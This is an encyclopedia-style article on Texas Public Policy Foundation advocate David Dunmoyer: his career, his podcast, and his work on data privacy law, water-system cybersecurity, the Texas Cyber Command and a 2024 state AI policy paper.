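# David Dunmoyer and technology policy at the Texas Public Policy Foundation

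## Career, role and public platform

David Dunmoyer is a policy advocate at the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a conservative think tank in Austin. For several years he directed Better Tech for Tomorrow, TPPF's technology policy campaign, which covers data privacy, cybersecurity, broadband, children's safety online and artificial intelligence. TPPF's online staff list gave his title as Associate Vice President, Campaigns, in August 2026, and he appears to still hold that post. Dunmoyer testifies before committees of the Texas Legislature, writes research papers and opinion pieces, and hosts a podcast on technology. Since December 2024 he has also been a member of the Texas Judicial Council, a state body that studies the courts.

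### Education and posts

Dunmoyer studied public relations at Texas Christian University and then earned a Master of Public Affairs from the LBJ School at the University of Texas at Austin. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) has published two compatible accounts of what he did next, and it is the only source for this part of his career. Its older biography, from his time as campaign director, mentions "several years working in public affairs and digital marketing" before he joined TPPF. The newer biography, online in August 2026, adds work for Republican leadership in Congress.

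Dunmoyer's earliest known post at TPPF was chief of staff to the executive team, under Kevin Roberts and Greg Sindelar. He must have started before 1 December 2021, when Sindelar was due to succeed Roberts as chief executive, according to TPPF's October press release, *Sindelar Promoted to Chief Executive Officer of TPPF* (2021). Roberts was leaving to lead the Heritage Foundation in Washington.

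Dunmoyer was both chief of staff and campaign director at the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) for a time. Another, undated TPPF page lists him under both titles, although the older biography suggests that he gave up the first job when he took the second. He had already begun to work on technology as chief of staff. *Testimony Before the Work Group on Blockchain Matters*, which he and Zach Whiting, TPPF's technology policy specialist, gave to a state panel on the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, lists him only as chief of staff. When Dunmoyer testified in 2023 for House Bill (HB) 4, a data privacy bill, he introduced himself only as campaign director.

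Dunmoyer had taken on water policy by the end of 2024. KTRH's *Intel Briefing* (2024), a Houston radio report from June of that year, identifies him only as director of the technology campaign, though the station may have left out water policy because the story was about AI. Six months later, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Dunmoyer, Bryant To Texas Judicial Council* (2024) gives his title as campaign director for Better Tech for Tomorrow and water policy.

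Dunmoyer's promotion to Associate Vice President is harder to date. TPPF still called him campaign director in its *Rebel Tech* listing for a March 2025 podcast episode, so the change probably came between that spring and August 2026. The new title suggests responsibility across TPPF's campaigns. Six other people on the August staff list are campaign directors, for subjects such as energy, taxation and border security, but no job title on the list mentions Better Tech for Tomorrow. TPPF's website still listed technology as an issue that month, so the work had not stopped, but it is unclear whether the campaign continues under its old name.

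The governor's press release of 3 December 2024 lists two outside roles for Dunmoyer. The first is a seat on the Texas Judicial Council, and the council's roster confirms that he is a citizen member until 30 June 2029. The Chief Justice of the Supreme Court of Texas chairs the council, and most of the other members are judges and legislators. The governor appoints six citizen members for six-year terms. Three of them belong to the State Bar, and two must not hold a licence to practise law. Dunmoyer, whose degrees are in public relations and public affairs, presumably fills one of the seats for non-lawyers. A six-year term ending in June 2029 began in mid-2023, so he joined partway through it.

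The governor's office also described Dunmoyer as a member of a standing committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). The committee drafts guidelines for designing, building and operating water systems so that they are protected against deliberate attack. However, the roster on ASCE's *Water Infrastructure Security Enhancements (WISE) Stand* page did not list him in November 2025. He may have left the committee by then, or the roster may be incomplete.

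### TPPF and Better Tech for Tomorrow

According to Ballotpedia's *Texas Public Policy Foundation*, James R. Leininger founded TPPF in 1989. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for candidates. Its stated mission is to defend "liberty, personal responsibility, and free enterprise" by educating policymakers and the public.

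TPPF's leaders have moved between the think tank and Republican administrations. Patrick Svitek of The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that Brooke Rollins worked for Governor Rick Perry before taking charge of TPPF in 2003, and that she left it for President Trump's White House. After that administration ended, Rollins returned as a senior adviser, as TPPF announced in *Brooke Rollins Returns to TPPF as Senior Advisor*, and Roberts and Sindelar were promoted. Wermus (2025) reported in *AFPI's New Leadership Team Promises to Advance America First Agenda* that Sindelar took a second job that year as interim head of the America First Policy Institute, which Rollins had co-founded, after Trump chose her to run the Department of Agriculture.

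It is less certain who led TPPF in late summer 2026. Sindelar was still chief executive in July, according to his TPPF biography, *Greg Sindelar*, but the August staff list omits him and begins with Robert Henneke, the executive director and general counsel.

American law does not require charities of this kind to name their donors publicly, so no full account of TPPF's funding exists. Its best-known board member is Tim Dunn, a West Texas oilman whom ProPublica identified as vice chair. ProPublica also reported that Empower Texans, a political committee funded by Dunn, gave nearly $350,000 to a candidate who tried to unseat a Republican state senator opposed to school vouchers. That contribution is evidence of Dunn's influence in Texas politics, but it is little guide to the size of any gift to TPPF. TPPF has given money to The Texas Tribune, which discloses the support and states that donors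 play no part in its journalism.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation's (TPPF) technology programme began with Whiting, whose hiring was announced while Sindelar was still executive director, and therefore before December 2021. Whiting had been a state senator in Iowa and, before that, an aide to a member of Congress, whose work included antitrust, privacy and communications law. TPPF asked him to develop "a conservative approach to technology policy" for Texas and the country. It was using the name Better Tech for Tomorrow by September 2022, when it published its first large technology paper, on data privacy. The San Antonio station KTSA covered the paper in *Texas think tank laying framework for 'Texas Digital Bill of Rights'* and quoted Whiting as the campaign's policy director.

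In their blockchain testimony, Whiting and Dunmoyer described the programme's method as "light-touch", TPPF's term for a few narrow legal limits in place of broad duties or licensing. They said the programme aimed to promote morality and civic virtue and to protect the privacy, safety and dignity of Texans. The method can conflict with these aims, since protecting children or personal data usually means putting new duties on companies. In much of his later advocacy, Dunmoyer argues, bill by bill, over which duties are worth having.

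Whiting was formally responsible for policy and Dunmoyer for the campaign to get it enacted, but both did research and testified, and they seem to have split the work by bill. In the 2023 session, Dunmoyer spoke for HB 4 and Whiting for HB 18, on children's use of digital services. A third colleague, Caroline Welton, divided her time as a policy scholar between Better Tech for Tomorrow and another campaign. Several people therefore deserve credit for the campaign's output, and Whiting was in place before Dunmoyer became the campaign's director.

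Whiting left during 2025. He was still a regular co-host of the podcast in February, and by December he was director of public policy at Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, according to TPPF's *Rebel Tech Podcast Ep. 25*. TPPF released an episode with Whiting as host in July but had recorded it by early March, at its Texas Policy Summit, so the release date doesn't show when he left.

### How the Texas Legislature hears from advocates

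Most of Dunmoyer's work follows the unusual calendar of the Texas Legislature. Bills move only from January to June of odd-numbered years (Fortune, 2025), unless the governor calls a special session. A bill that doesn't pass in that period generally has to wait two years, and its sponsor must refile it under a new number.

Between legislative sessions, committees study subjects that the leaders of each chamber assign to them as "interim charges". The Texas Senate (2024) charged one committee with studying how social media affects children, checking how HB 18 was working and recommending further law. Committees hold interim hearings and invite or accept testimony before anyone has filed a bill. Advocates can have considerable influence at this stage because legislators are still deciding what a bill should contain. The same process was under way in 2026, when the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported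 that lawmakers were weighing the effects of data centres ahead of the session that opens in January 2027.

Once a session begins, the leadership of each chamber refers bills to committees, which hold public hearings where anyone may speak. Witnesses register for the bill, against it or "on" it, which means offering information without taking a side. The clerk's witness list records each person's name, position and organisation, or "Self" for those who represent only themselves. It also shows who spoke and who only registered a view. In one *Witness List* from the Texas Legislature, for example, a representative of the small-business group NFIB Texas testified for HB 394, and someone from the Texas Association of Business registered support without speaking.

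These lists are useful evidence about a career like Dunmoyer's because the Legislature rather than TPPF compiles them. They show that a person turned up and took a position, but not that a legislator changed a vote or a clause as a result.

### Podcast, press and commentary

Dunmoyer's most regular outlet is *Rebel Tech*, a podcast that TPPF launched in 2024 with Dunmoyer and Whiting as hosts. They introduced themselves and their approach to AI and children's safety in *Rebel Tech Podcast Episode 0*. In *Rebel Tech Podcast Episode 1*, Whiting interviewed Dunmoyer about data privacy. Episodes are usually a conversation with one guest. The *Rebel Tech Podcast* (2025) listings show eight episodes from February to December of that year, with a gap from July to November. Full interviews ran for 43 to 56 minutes, and shorter episodes, two of them from the Texas Policy Summit, ran for about 20 minutes.

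Some guests were legislators with technology bills of their own. In *Rebel Tech Podcast Episode 4*, Dunmoyer interviewed Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, about his plans for AI in Texas. Capriglione later wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), and Dunmoyer testified for it in 2025. Senator Tan Parker discussed the technology agenda for that session in *Rebel Tech Podcast Episode 5*. The interviews gave Dunmoyer public time with legislators he was trying to persuade, who could set out their plans in a friendly setting.

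Two other guests, Brett Tolman and Christian Cochran, work for Right on Crime, TPPF's criminal justice initiative. They discussed policing and AI in separate episodes. Whiting returned in December 2025 with Brian Morgenstern, a vice president at Riot, to talk about bitcoin policy, in which their employer has a commercial interest. Guests from outside TPPF's circle included Maurine Molak, who co-founded David's Legacy Foundation after the death of her son. She spoke in November 2025 about cyberbullying and social media addiction.

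Dunmoyer continued the show after Whiting left. In *Rebel Tech Episode 27*, online by June 2026, he and the attorney Dominic Cruciani discussed AI in legal practice and Cruciani's testimony on TRAIGA. Cruciani chairs the Houston branch of TPPF's Liberty Leadership Council, a membership group that people join through the think tank's donation pages.

Dunmoyer and Whiting were also guests on TPPF's weekly politics show, *The Right Idea*, in an episode that spent more than half an hour on AI and the government's role in overseeing technology. TPPF posts videos of its staff at hearings, including *TPPF's David Dunmoyer Testifies in support of HB 149* (Dunmoyer, 2025). TRAIGA passed under that bill number.

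Outside TPPF, Dunmoyer appears most often in conservative media. The Daily Wire, a national conservative outlet, published his opinion piece against a widely used brand of licence-plate reader, *Flock Cameras Are An Assault On Your Constitutional Freedoms*. In it he cited TPPF polling and named TPPF as his employer. The Cannon Online, which also republishes TPPF testimony, carried the same article. Dunmoyer has also been a guest on the Salcedo Storm podcast, which Texas Scorecard, another conservative outlet, distributes.

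Independent news coverage is limited and consists mainly of short quotations. In the fullest example, from June 2024, KTRH quoted Dunmoyer at length on AI regulation but quoted nobody else. Its reporter also referred to California's "woke mandates" without attributing the phrase to anyone. KTSA's story on the data privacy paper listed the paper's key points and included no outside comment.

Larger newsrooms focused on legislators when covering the same legislation. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), a report on HB 149, begins with Capriglione and Senator Charles Schwertner, the bill's Senate sponsor. Dunmoyer and TPPF have therefore largely built his public profile themselves, and the firmest evidence of his work outside that profile is in state records.

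## Data privacy, cybersecurity and infrastructure

### The Texas Digital Bill of Rights

Texas had no comprehensive law on consumer data in 2022. One privacy bill had stalled in committee in 2019, and another never got a hearing in 2021. *Why Texas Needs a Digital Bill of Rights*, a September 2022 TPPF research paper by Dunmoyer and Whiting, compares the laws of five other states and the European Union and proposes one for Texas. Whiting said in the press release, *TPPF Announces Texas Digital Bill of Rights*, that privacy reform would be the "bedrock for prudent tech policy" in the state.

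Much of the paper describes how companies gather personal data and what they do with it. People provide some of it when they open an account. Companies collect much more by placing tracking software on other firms' websites, and in 2020 Google's was on nearly 80% of sites in the United States. Users nominally agree to this, but Dunmoyer and Whiting cited a finding that 91% of American consumers accept terms of service without reading them.

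They were most critical of data brokers, companies that buy, combine and resell personal information. A witness at a 2013 congressional hearing described brokers' lists of rape victims and of people with HIV or AIDS, for sale at $79 per 1,000 names. In a later case, a lawyer with a grudge against a federal judge got her address through a broker, killed her son and badly wounded her husband. Data that companies store but don't sell is also a risk, since breaches exposed more than 22 billion records in 2021.

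Dunmoyer and Whiting proposed giving Texans five rights: to find out what data a company holds about them and who else has seen it, to correct mistakes, to delete any personal data, to take their data to another service, and to opt out of its sale or its use in targeted advertising. Companies would generally have 45 days to answer a request. Dunmoyer and Whiting also suggested a ban on refusing service or charging more to people who use these rights, but only as a "bonus consideration", because they thought it raised constitutional questions. The law would cover for-profit businesses with more than 50 employees and data on more than 5,000 people, households or devices, as well as those with revenue above $25 million or at least half their revenue from processing personal data.

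Dunmoyer and Whiting proposed tougher enforcement than most states' privacy laws provided. The attorney general could fine companies after giving them 30 days to fix a problem, but this "cure period" would end once the law was five years old. Individuals could also sue, alone or as a class, if a company's poor security exposed certain sensitive information. Only California, of the five states with privacy laws, had such a private right of action. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, had found that many users in California couldn't locate the link for opting out of data sales, and it wanted a tighter cure period. They used its study to argue for a simpler, one-step opt-out and for phasing out the cure period.

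### Personal data as property

Dunmoyer and Whiting based the proposal on the claim, argued in a long footnote, that data is property and belongs to the person who generates it. They compared that person to a painter, who owns the picture even though somebody else made the canvas. They also cited the Texas Tax Code, which defines property as anything "capable of private ownership" and distinguishes tangible things, which people can measure or perceive, from intangible ones, which they can't. They reasoned that data should count as tangible because people can measure it, but they cared more that the law should treat it as property at all.

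They asked the Legislature to write this ownership into statute, so that a company would hold personal data "on loan" and the user could recall it at any time. For this reason, they wanted the right of deletion to cover all personal data, not only the sensitive kind. They also called private lawsuits "crucial" because an owner can normally sue over damage to property without waiting for the attorney general to act.

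The main objection to treating personal data as ordinary property is that users could sign it away for good in the same unread terms of service that worried Dunmoyer and Whiting. Users would then have less protection than under a privacy right that no contract can remove. The idea of a loan avoids this problem only if users can never sell their data outright, but Dunmoyer and Whiting also wanted them to be free to dispose of it.

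The comparison with a painter also has a weakness, because the customer is more like the painter's sitter. A shop's record of a sale describes the customer, but the shop made the record, and it describes the shop's business too. The Tax Code doesn't settle the question either, because critics of the property view dispute whether data can be privately owned at all. Dunmoyer and Whiting did not answer these objections, but most of the rights they wanted don't depend on the answer, since a legislature can order companies to correct or delete records without deciding who owns them.

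### HB 4 and the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act

Legislators took up privacy again in the 2023 session, and in February Capriglione filed HB 1844. *Texas State Representative Introduces Comprehensive State Privacy Bill Draft*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, described the bill as modelled on Virginia's law. Dunmoyer and Whiting had noted complaints that special interests had weakened that law. HB 4, which eventually passed, took the same basic approach to enforcement as Virginia's law.

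Dunmoyer published a favourable *Bill Analysis* (2023) of HB 4 in March and testified for the bill in both chambers. At the House hearing on 13 March he called the status quo "simply unacceptable", according to Communications Daily's *Industry Praises Texas Privacy Bill's Interoperability at Hearing* (2023). In written testimony to a Senate committee on 4 May, co-signed by Whiting, Dunmoyer (2023) called privacy reform the "single most important technology issue" for the campaign and again described data as the individual's property. He praised the bill's consumer rights, its limits on how much data companies may collect and its "strong and clear enforcement" by the attorney general.

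Dunmoyer did not mention private lawsuits, which he and Whiting had called crucial eight months earlier, or ask for an end date for the cure period. He gave no reason, but he may have thought a bill without these provisions had a better chance of passing.

The House passed HB 4 by 146 votes to none, Texas Scorecard reported, and it became law in June 2023 as the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. The consumer rights in the Act are close to those TPPF had proposed. The Act also includes the ban on discrimination that Dunmoyer and Whiting had treated as optional. Companies must assess the risks of activities such as selling personal data or using it for targeted advertising, and make the assessments available to the attorney general. The Texas State Law Library's *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act* (2024) lists the categories of "sensitive data", including health conditions, religion, immigration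 status, precise location and any personal data of a child under 13.

Both the Act and TPPF's proposal exempt nonprofits. The Texas Attorney General's *Texas Data Privacy And Security Act* also describes an exemption for small businesses, which the Act defines by federal standards instead of TPPF's cut-off of 50 employees. Some data, including certain credit, medical and student records, is also exempt because federal laws already govern it.

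The largest difference is in enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explained in *Texas Legislature Becomes the Tenth State to Pass a Consumer Data Privacy*. Texans can complain to that office but can't sue under the Act. Dunmoyer's analysis of the bill also describes a 30-day cure period and gives no end date for it.

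Consumer Reports opposed the bill in a letter to the House committee, *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, H.B 4* (2023), which said the bill would "do little to protect Texas consumers' personal information" or to rein in companies like Google and Facebook. It still opposed the bill seven weeks later, when it testified against it in the Senate, according to the Texas Legislature's witness list. A witness for EFF-Austin, a local digital rights group, also testified against the bill.

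Consumer advocates were divided, however. Texas Appleseed, a social justice nonprofit, supported HB 4 because domestic violence survivors lacked the protection it would provide. Its analyst had reservations about giving companies 45 days to handle a request, a period TPPF had also proposed.

Microsoft, the technology trade group TechNet and the Texas Association of Business all testified for the bill in the House. Dunmoyer was therefore on the same side as much of the technology industry, and opposed to the organisation whose research he had used in 2022. Industry support suggests that companies expected to find the Act acceptable, but it doesn't prove that the Act is weak, since they had reason to want rules similar to those in other states. The business association's lobbyist hoped HB 4 would contain the only such privacy rules of the session.

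### Water systems and the 2024 infrastructure testimony

In May 2024 the Speaker of the Texas House created a select committee on hostile foreign organisations, with Representative Cole Hefner as chair. Chuck DeVore of TPPF testified in July about Chinese purchases of American land. Dunmoyer submitted a written *Testimony before the House Select Committee* (2024), which Whiting also signed, for a hearing in Tyler on 10 September. It covers critical infrastructure (systems such as water and power whose failure would endanger the public), mainly water.

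Operators used to keep many of these systems off the internet, which is called an air gap. Remote working and "smart city" projects have since connected them, and Dunmoyer argued that spending on security had not kept pace. His main example was Muleshoe, Texas, where a water tower overflowed on 18 January 2024 and lost tens of thousands of gallons. Attackers had used a remote login to enter the software that monitors and controls the water system. They did not poison the water. The city later replaced its default passwords and added a second identity check at login. In Hale Center, another Texas town, attackers tried about 37,000 times to get through the city's firewall.

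Dunmoyer treated these attacks as Russia's own work and as practice for something larger. There is good evidence outside TPPF that the Muleshoe attack happened. US Representative Brian Babin gave a similar account of the overflow in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*. It is less clear who ordered the attack. At the Tyler hearing, the state's chief information security officer, Tony Sauerhoff, said that the US government had sanctioned two members of a Russian activist group over attacks in Muleshoe and Abernathy, according to the Texas House Select Committee on Securing Texas from Hostile Foreign Organizations' *Interim Report* (2024). Those sanctions do not prove that the Russian state directed the attack.

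Dunmoyer also blamed a "reactionary, fragmented system of governance", presumably meaning that officials act only after an attack and that nobody is in overall charge. He gave little history to support this. He promised a survey of state and federal responses but discussed little beyond federal AI guidelines, which he called "devoid of much substance". His best evidence was that Texas had cybersecurity standards for water systems but left them voluntary.

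Dunmoyer reasoned that a cyberattacker needs a motive, an opportunity and the capability to act. Connected systems provide the opportunity, and AI adds capability, especially for people with little skill. He focused on spearphishing, in which an attacker poses as a colleague or client to trick a particular person into giving up information or opening a harmful file. AI tools can translate the message, imitate the supposed sender's style from social media posts and produce many versions quickly. He also described an employee who paid out $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes, or AI-generated likenesses, of the company's chief financial officer and other staff.

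Dunmoyer also saw defensive uses for AI, such as flagging a strange chemical reading before water reaches customers or detecting unusual traffic on a network. He cited figures showing that organisations with early tools of this kind needed 214 days on average to find and stop a data breach, instead of 322. But the case for better security at water systems did not depend on AI, since he cited no AI-assisted attack on one and the Muleshoe attackers had needed only a remote login.

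He asked the Legislature to:

- make the standards of the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, compulsory for water systems, with financial penalties for those that don't comply;
- invest in technical education, since Texas had about 36,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs, and tie funding more closely to results;
- require each water district, or each region of small towns or counties, to have a full-time cybersecurity manager, who would also report attacks;
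- train staff at critical facilities every quarter instead of once a year;
- require each water district to audit its cybersecurity twice a year, which would also show the state where to spend money;
- have DIR write standard contract terms so that suppliers provide strong security by default;
- create a grant programme or, preferably, a revolving fund that makes cheap loans to water districts and lends out the repayments again; and
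- consider the effects of AI on infrastructure, with the light-touch approach that TPPF favours.

Most of Dunmoyer's plan consists of compulsory standards, managers and audits, which are broad duties of the kind that TPPF usually resists for private companies. Water districts are generally public bodies, though, so the state would mostly be regulating its own local governments. Cost is a harder problem. Dunmoyer acknowledged that it had been the barrier to change, but he did not estimate the cost of his own plan, and a loan is a poor way to pay a manager's salary every year. Sharing a manager between small towns would reduce the cost.

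Dunmoyer presented a seven-point plan for water systems to a Senate committee, as TPPF announced in *TPPF's Better Tech for Tomorrow Campaign Director Invited to Testify*. The committee gave his testimony several pages in its December report, nearly all on threats and AI, but adopted none of the seven proposals. Its closest recommendation was a statewide exercise to test how Texas would cope with a war in the Pacific, with particular attention to supply chains and infrastructure cybersecurity.

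### HB 150 and the Texas Cyber Command

Governor Greg Abbott declared a new cybersecurity agency an emergency item in his 2025 State of the State address. HB 150, by Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker, created it as the Texas Cyber Command, based in San Antonio. According to its *About the agency*, the command sets cybersecurity policies and standards for state government, gathers intelligence on attackers, helps train workers and supports organisations under attack. It also has a forensic laboratory to preserve evidence. Timothy White, a retired vice admiral, became its first chief in September 2025. The command must finish taking over DIR's cybersecurity work by 31 December 2026.

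Dunmoyer was one of ten people who testified for HB 150 at its House hearing on 19 March 2025. The Texas Legislature's witness list also includes the Texas Association of Business, the policy group Texas 2036, the security company Armis and several witnesses from San Antonio, which stood to gain a state agency. Nobody registered against the bill, and two officials from DIR, which would lose part of its work under the bill, registered as neutral. Dunmoyer testified again in the Senate on 20 May, alongside witnesses including Michael Lucci of State Armor, a group that campaigns for state laws against foreign threats. TPPF posted the video as *TPPF's David Dunmoyer testifies in support of HB 150* (2025). His testimony probably made little difference to whether the bill passed, because the governor supported it and there was so little opposition.

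The Senate passed HB 150 on 27 May and Abbott signed it on 2 June, according to Plural's *HB 150* (2025). Government Technology reported in *Texas Bill Leaves UTSA's Role in Cyber Command Unclear* that the final text left out the administrative role Abbott had promised the University of Texas at San Antonio. In *TPPF Applauds Passage of the Texas Cyber Command*, Dunmoyer said that America had been playing "catch up and clean up" after Chinese and Russian attacks, and called the state's water systems "soft targets".

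Texas Cyber Command meets only part of Dunmoyer's 2024 plan for water. Texas now has a central agency with duties in training and standards, as he wanted, although he had expected the Department of Information Resources to do the job. Local governments and private infrastructure operators get the command's services by contract, and its description of its duties doesn't mention mandatory managers or twice-yearly audits for water districts. A small district that doesn't sign a contract could still have the weaknesses that Muleshoe had in 2024.

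TPPF's Chuck DeVore has also testified on infrastructure, before another House committee. *Chuck DeVore Testifies Before Texas House Homeland Security* records that he ranked a conflict with China over Taiwan as the most serious risk to the state's grid, energy, water and ports.

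## The 2024 paper on AI policy

Two months after Dunmoyer's testimony on water systems, TPPF published a much broader study of AI. Whiting and Dunmoyer (2024) wrote *Promise and Peril* to help Texas legislators decide what to regulate in the session that opened in January 2025. They explained the technology, worked through nearly a dozen case studies and surveyed rules at every level from local to international, before turning to policy principles for Texas. The arguments are both men's, except where the paper quotes Dunmoyer's own statements.

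TPPF advertised the paper as "the first regulatory road map for artificial intelligence" in a newsletter that The Gilmer Mirror ran as *Today's Cannon*. This was an exaggeration, because the paper itself describes a road map that a US Senate working group released in May 2024 and a broad AI law that Colorado passed the same month.

### Definitions and the reach of a law

Whiting and Dunmoyer argued that legislators must define AI's technical parts carefully, because the definitions determine what a law covers and whether anyone can enforce it. They began with a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under this definition, a law on "AI" with no further detail could apply to spam filters as well as chatbots.

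They then divided AI into weak and strong. Weak AI performs specific tasks, and their examples were Siri, spam filters and ChatGPT. Strong AI would include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as conscious and equal to human intelligence, and superintelligence, which would surpass it. They called strong AI strictly theoretical.

However, Whiting and Dunmoyer did not keep to their own scheme. They reproduced a table from the AI company Google DeepMind that lists ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "emerging AGI", and they later called Gemini an "AGI system". The table ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they cover, with no test for consciousness. A law on AGI that used DeepMind's definition could have applied to chatbots already on sale in 2024, whereas requiring consciousness would probably have excluded every system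 then available.

Their best example of how a definition decides a law's scope is Texas's ban on AI-generated sexual images of children. The 2023 law, HB 2700, covered only images in which a viewer could recognise the child as an actual person. Prosecutors told a hearing in June 2024 that this wording hindered them. Whiting and Dunmoyer suggested that the law instead cover images "indistinguishable" from those of a real child, as South Dakota's does. The ban would then also cover realistic images of children who don't exist.

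New York City's law on hiring software has a similar difficulty. Employers must have tools audited for bias every year only if the tools "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Whiting and Dunmoyer cited a Cornell University study of 391 employers that found just 18 audit reports and 13 public notices. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, but others may not have used such tools or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition.

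### The case for light state regulation

Whiting and Dunmoyer expected large benefits from AI, including faster drug discovery, less paperwork for doctors and better detection of fraud. IBM's software, for instance, helped Iowa's Medicaid programme recover $41.5 million in fraudulent claims over two years. The dangers they described included cloned voices, mass surveillance and biased decisions about jobs and loans. A political consultant paid $150 for a fake recording of President Biden urging Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the recording by phone.

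Whiting and Dunmoyer did not trust the industry to deal with these dangers alone. Google, OpenAI and others publish principles for responsible AI, but the two thought technology companies often used such statements as publicity while fighting laws that would bind them. They also suspected large companies of preferring federal rules that those companies could shape to keep out start-ups.

The 2024 paper described Congress as "prone to talk without meaningful action". It acknowledged that uniform rules are usually better than a patchwork, but argued that Texas should not wait for them. TPPF proposed that states regulate AI and bar cities from making their own rules. This argument treats state regulation as a second-best choice, and it would be much weaker if Congress passed a good law.

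The paper called for the state's limits on AI to be "light-touch" and "values-driven", and named human dignity, privacy, transparency and accountability as the values. It also expressed hope that Texas would enact a "comprehensive AI regulatory framework", and described New York's notice, audit and disclosure requirements for private employers as strong and in line with Texas privacy law.

Dunmoyer had been much less patient with federal rules. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI assigned over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, and Dunmoyer called it "a road to regulatory hell paved with good intentions". He considered many of its goals laudable but complained that it did not make clear who would achieve them or how. He also suspected the administration of preparing the way for a new agency.

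"Light-touch" therefore only roughly describes what Whiting and Dunmoyer would accept, since an audit can be cheap or ruinously expensive depending on who must do it and how often. Their case studies give a better idea.

### Healthcare, policing and schools

One of the paper's most hopeful examples in healthcare was software that reads scans. Stanford researchers had an algorithm check 420 chest X-rays for 14 diseases. It matched radiologists on ten of them, did worse on three and better on one. It finished in 90 seconds, while the radiologists took about three hours. Whiting and Dunmoyer thought such tools could shorten waiting times, especially in rural areas, which struggle to recruit radiologists.

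They illustrated the danger with Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse whose hospital's software wrongly flagged a patient as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the software had misread a high white blood cell count caused by the patient's leukaemia. She needed a doctor's approval to override it and faced discipline if she was wrong, so she drew blood as the rules required.

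Whiting and Dunmoyer concluded that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them. They said patients should know when they are dealing with AI and give informed consent, and hospitals should train staff and have procedures for AI errors. These proposals are sensible, but they might not have helped Beebe. Her hospital already had a human involved in the decision, but she lacked the authority to disagree, and Whiting and Dunmoyer did not say whether a nurse should have that authority.

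The 2024 paper is more specific about policing, especially automated licence-plate readers, which Dunmoyer also criticised in The Daily Wire. These cameras record the plate, place and time of every passing vehicle. In Lexington, Kentucky, they helped cut the average time to recover a stolen car from more than ten days to about five. But in a study of 63 California police agencies, only 0.05% of the data was relevant to public safety when the cameras captured it.

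Whiting and Dunmoyer also described the case of David Zayas, whom police stopped in New York in 2022. Software had searched 1.6 billion plate records and found that his journeys resembled a drug trafficker's. Police found crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000 in his car, and he pleaded guilty to drug trafficking. Whiting and Dunmoyer had no sympathy for Zayas, but they objected that the same system could track millions of Texans with no connection to crime. They proposed that legislators:

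- make sure that data broker registry laws cover plate-reader companies operating in Texas;
- require strong privacy and cybersecurity protections in contracts with suppliers;
- consider limits on the exchange of data between private companies and police, which can get round the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches;
- ban transfers of data to entities that hostile foreign nations own or operate, or that are located in those countries;
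- reduce the data that agencies hold, through "sensible retention limits", rules on who may see it and regular audits; and
- require agencies with access to use two-factor authentication, change default passwords and immediately delete accounts that should no longer work.

The last item is precise enough to put into a bill almost unchanged, but the limit on keeping data is too vague because Whiting and Dunmoyer did not choose a number. They listed other states' limits, which ranged from three minutes in New Hampshire, for data unconnected to a crime, to 150 days in Arkansas. A legislator could follow their advice and still let police keep records on every driver for five months.

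On facial recognition, the paper suggested strengthening privacy law against data brokers and limiting or even banning government purchases of personal data. For the courts, it recommended that legislators review the chapter of the Texas Government Code that defines the practice of law and state which uses of AI that definition covers.

Whiting and Dunmoyer were gentler on schools. Texas was introducing software to grade 75% of the written answers in its standardised tests. Human graders would take the rest, including answers the software could not score confidently. The state's education agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Whiting and Dunmoyer reported teachers' and students' doubts about fairness, and warned more generally that AI could weaken critical thinking. They said AI should support the human parts of education without replacing them, but did not say whether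 machine grading on this scale went too far.

### The principle that technology should serve humanity

These cases rest on a principle that Whiting and Dunmoyer called their "North Star", that AI is a tool that should serve humanity, "not the other way around". TPPF had made the same point in 2023 in an unsigned commentary in The Cannon Online, soon after Governor Abbott signed the law creating an advisory council on the state's use of AI.

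The principle is clear when a machine would take over a decision that people think only a person should make. Whiting and Dunmoyer said that the choice to end a dying patient's treatment belongs to the patient or family, with a doctor's advice, and "never" to a machine. They also said that AI should not replace a jury in deciding whether a party has proved its case. Both rules are definite enough for a legislature to enact.

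The principle is less useful when people's interests conflict. A license plate reader helps the owner of a stolen car but harms the driver who doesn't want the police to know which church she attends. Both are part of humanity, so the principle can't be used to choose between them. Whiting and Dunmoyer decided such cases with a separate rule that policing policy should put civil liberties ahead of urgency. Many police chiefs would presumably accept the principle but reject this rule.

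Even the preference for assisting people over replacing them can be hard to apply. Whiting and Dunmoyer suggested that software could check all low-risk scans and send only possible abnormalities to a radiologist. This would free the radiologist for harder cases, but if nobody else looked at the scans the software cleared, the software would have replaced a doctor for those patients. That might be reasonable where doctors are scarce, but a hospital couldn't use the principle to decide how many missed cancers would be too many.

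### Catastrophic risk and frontier models

Whiting and Dunmoyer were most concerned about catastrophic risks from people misusing AI or giving it too much authority. Their clearest example was a nuclear weapons system built to retaliate automatically against a missile. They argued that a single error by such a system could destroy civilisation, and that its designers would have almost no data on nuclear war to train it on. They also reported fears that America's adversaries could use AI to create biological weapons.

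But they also wanted the United States to win the military race in AI, and thought military projects would probably need exemptions from ordinary regulation, with suitable oversight. The quality of that oversight would matter a great deal, because the exemptions could cover the weapons that worried them.

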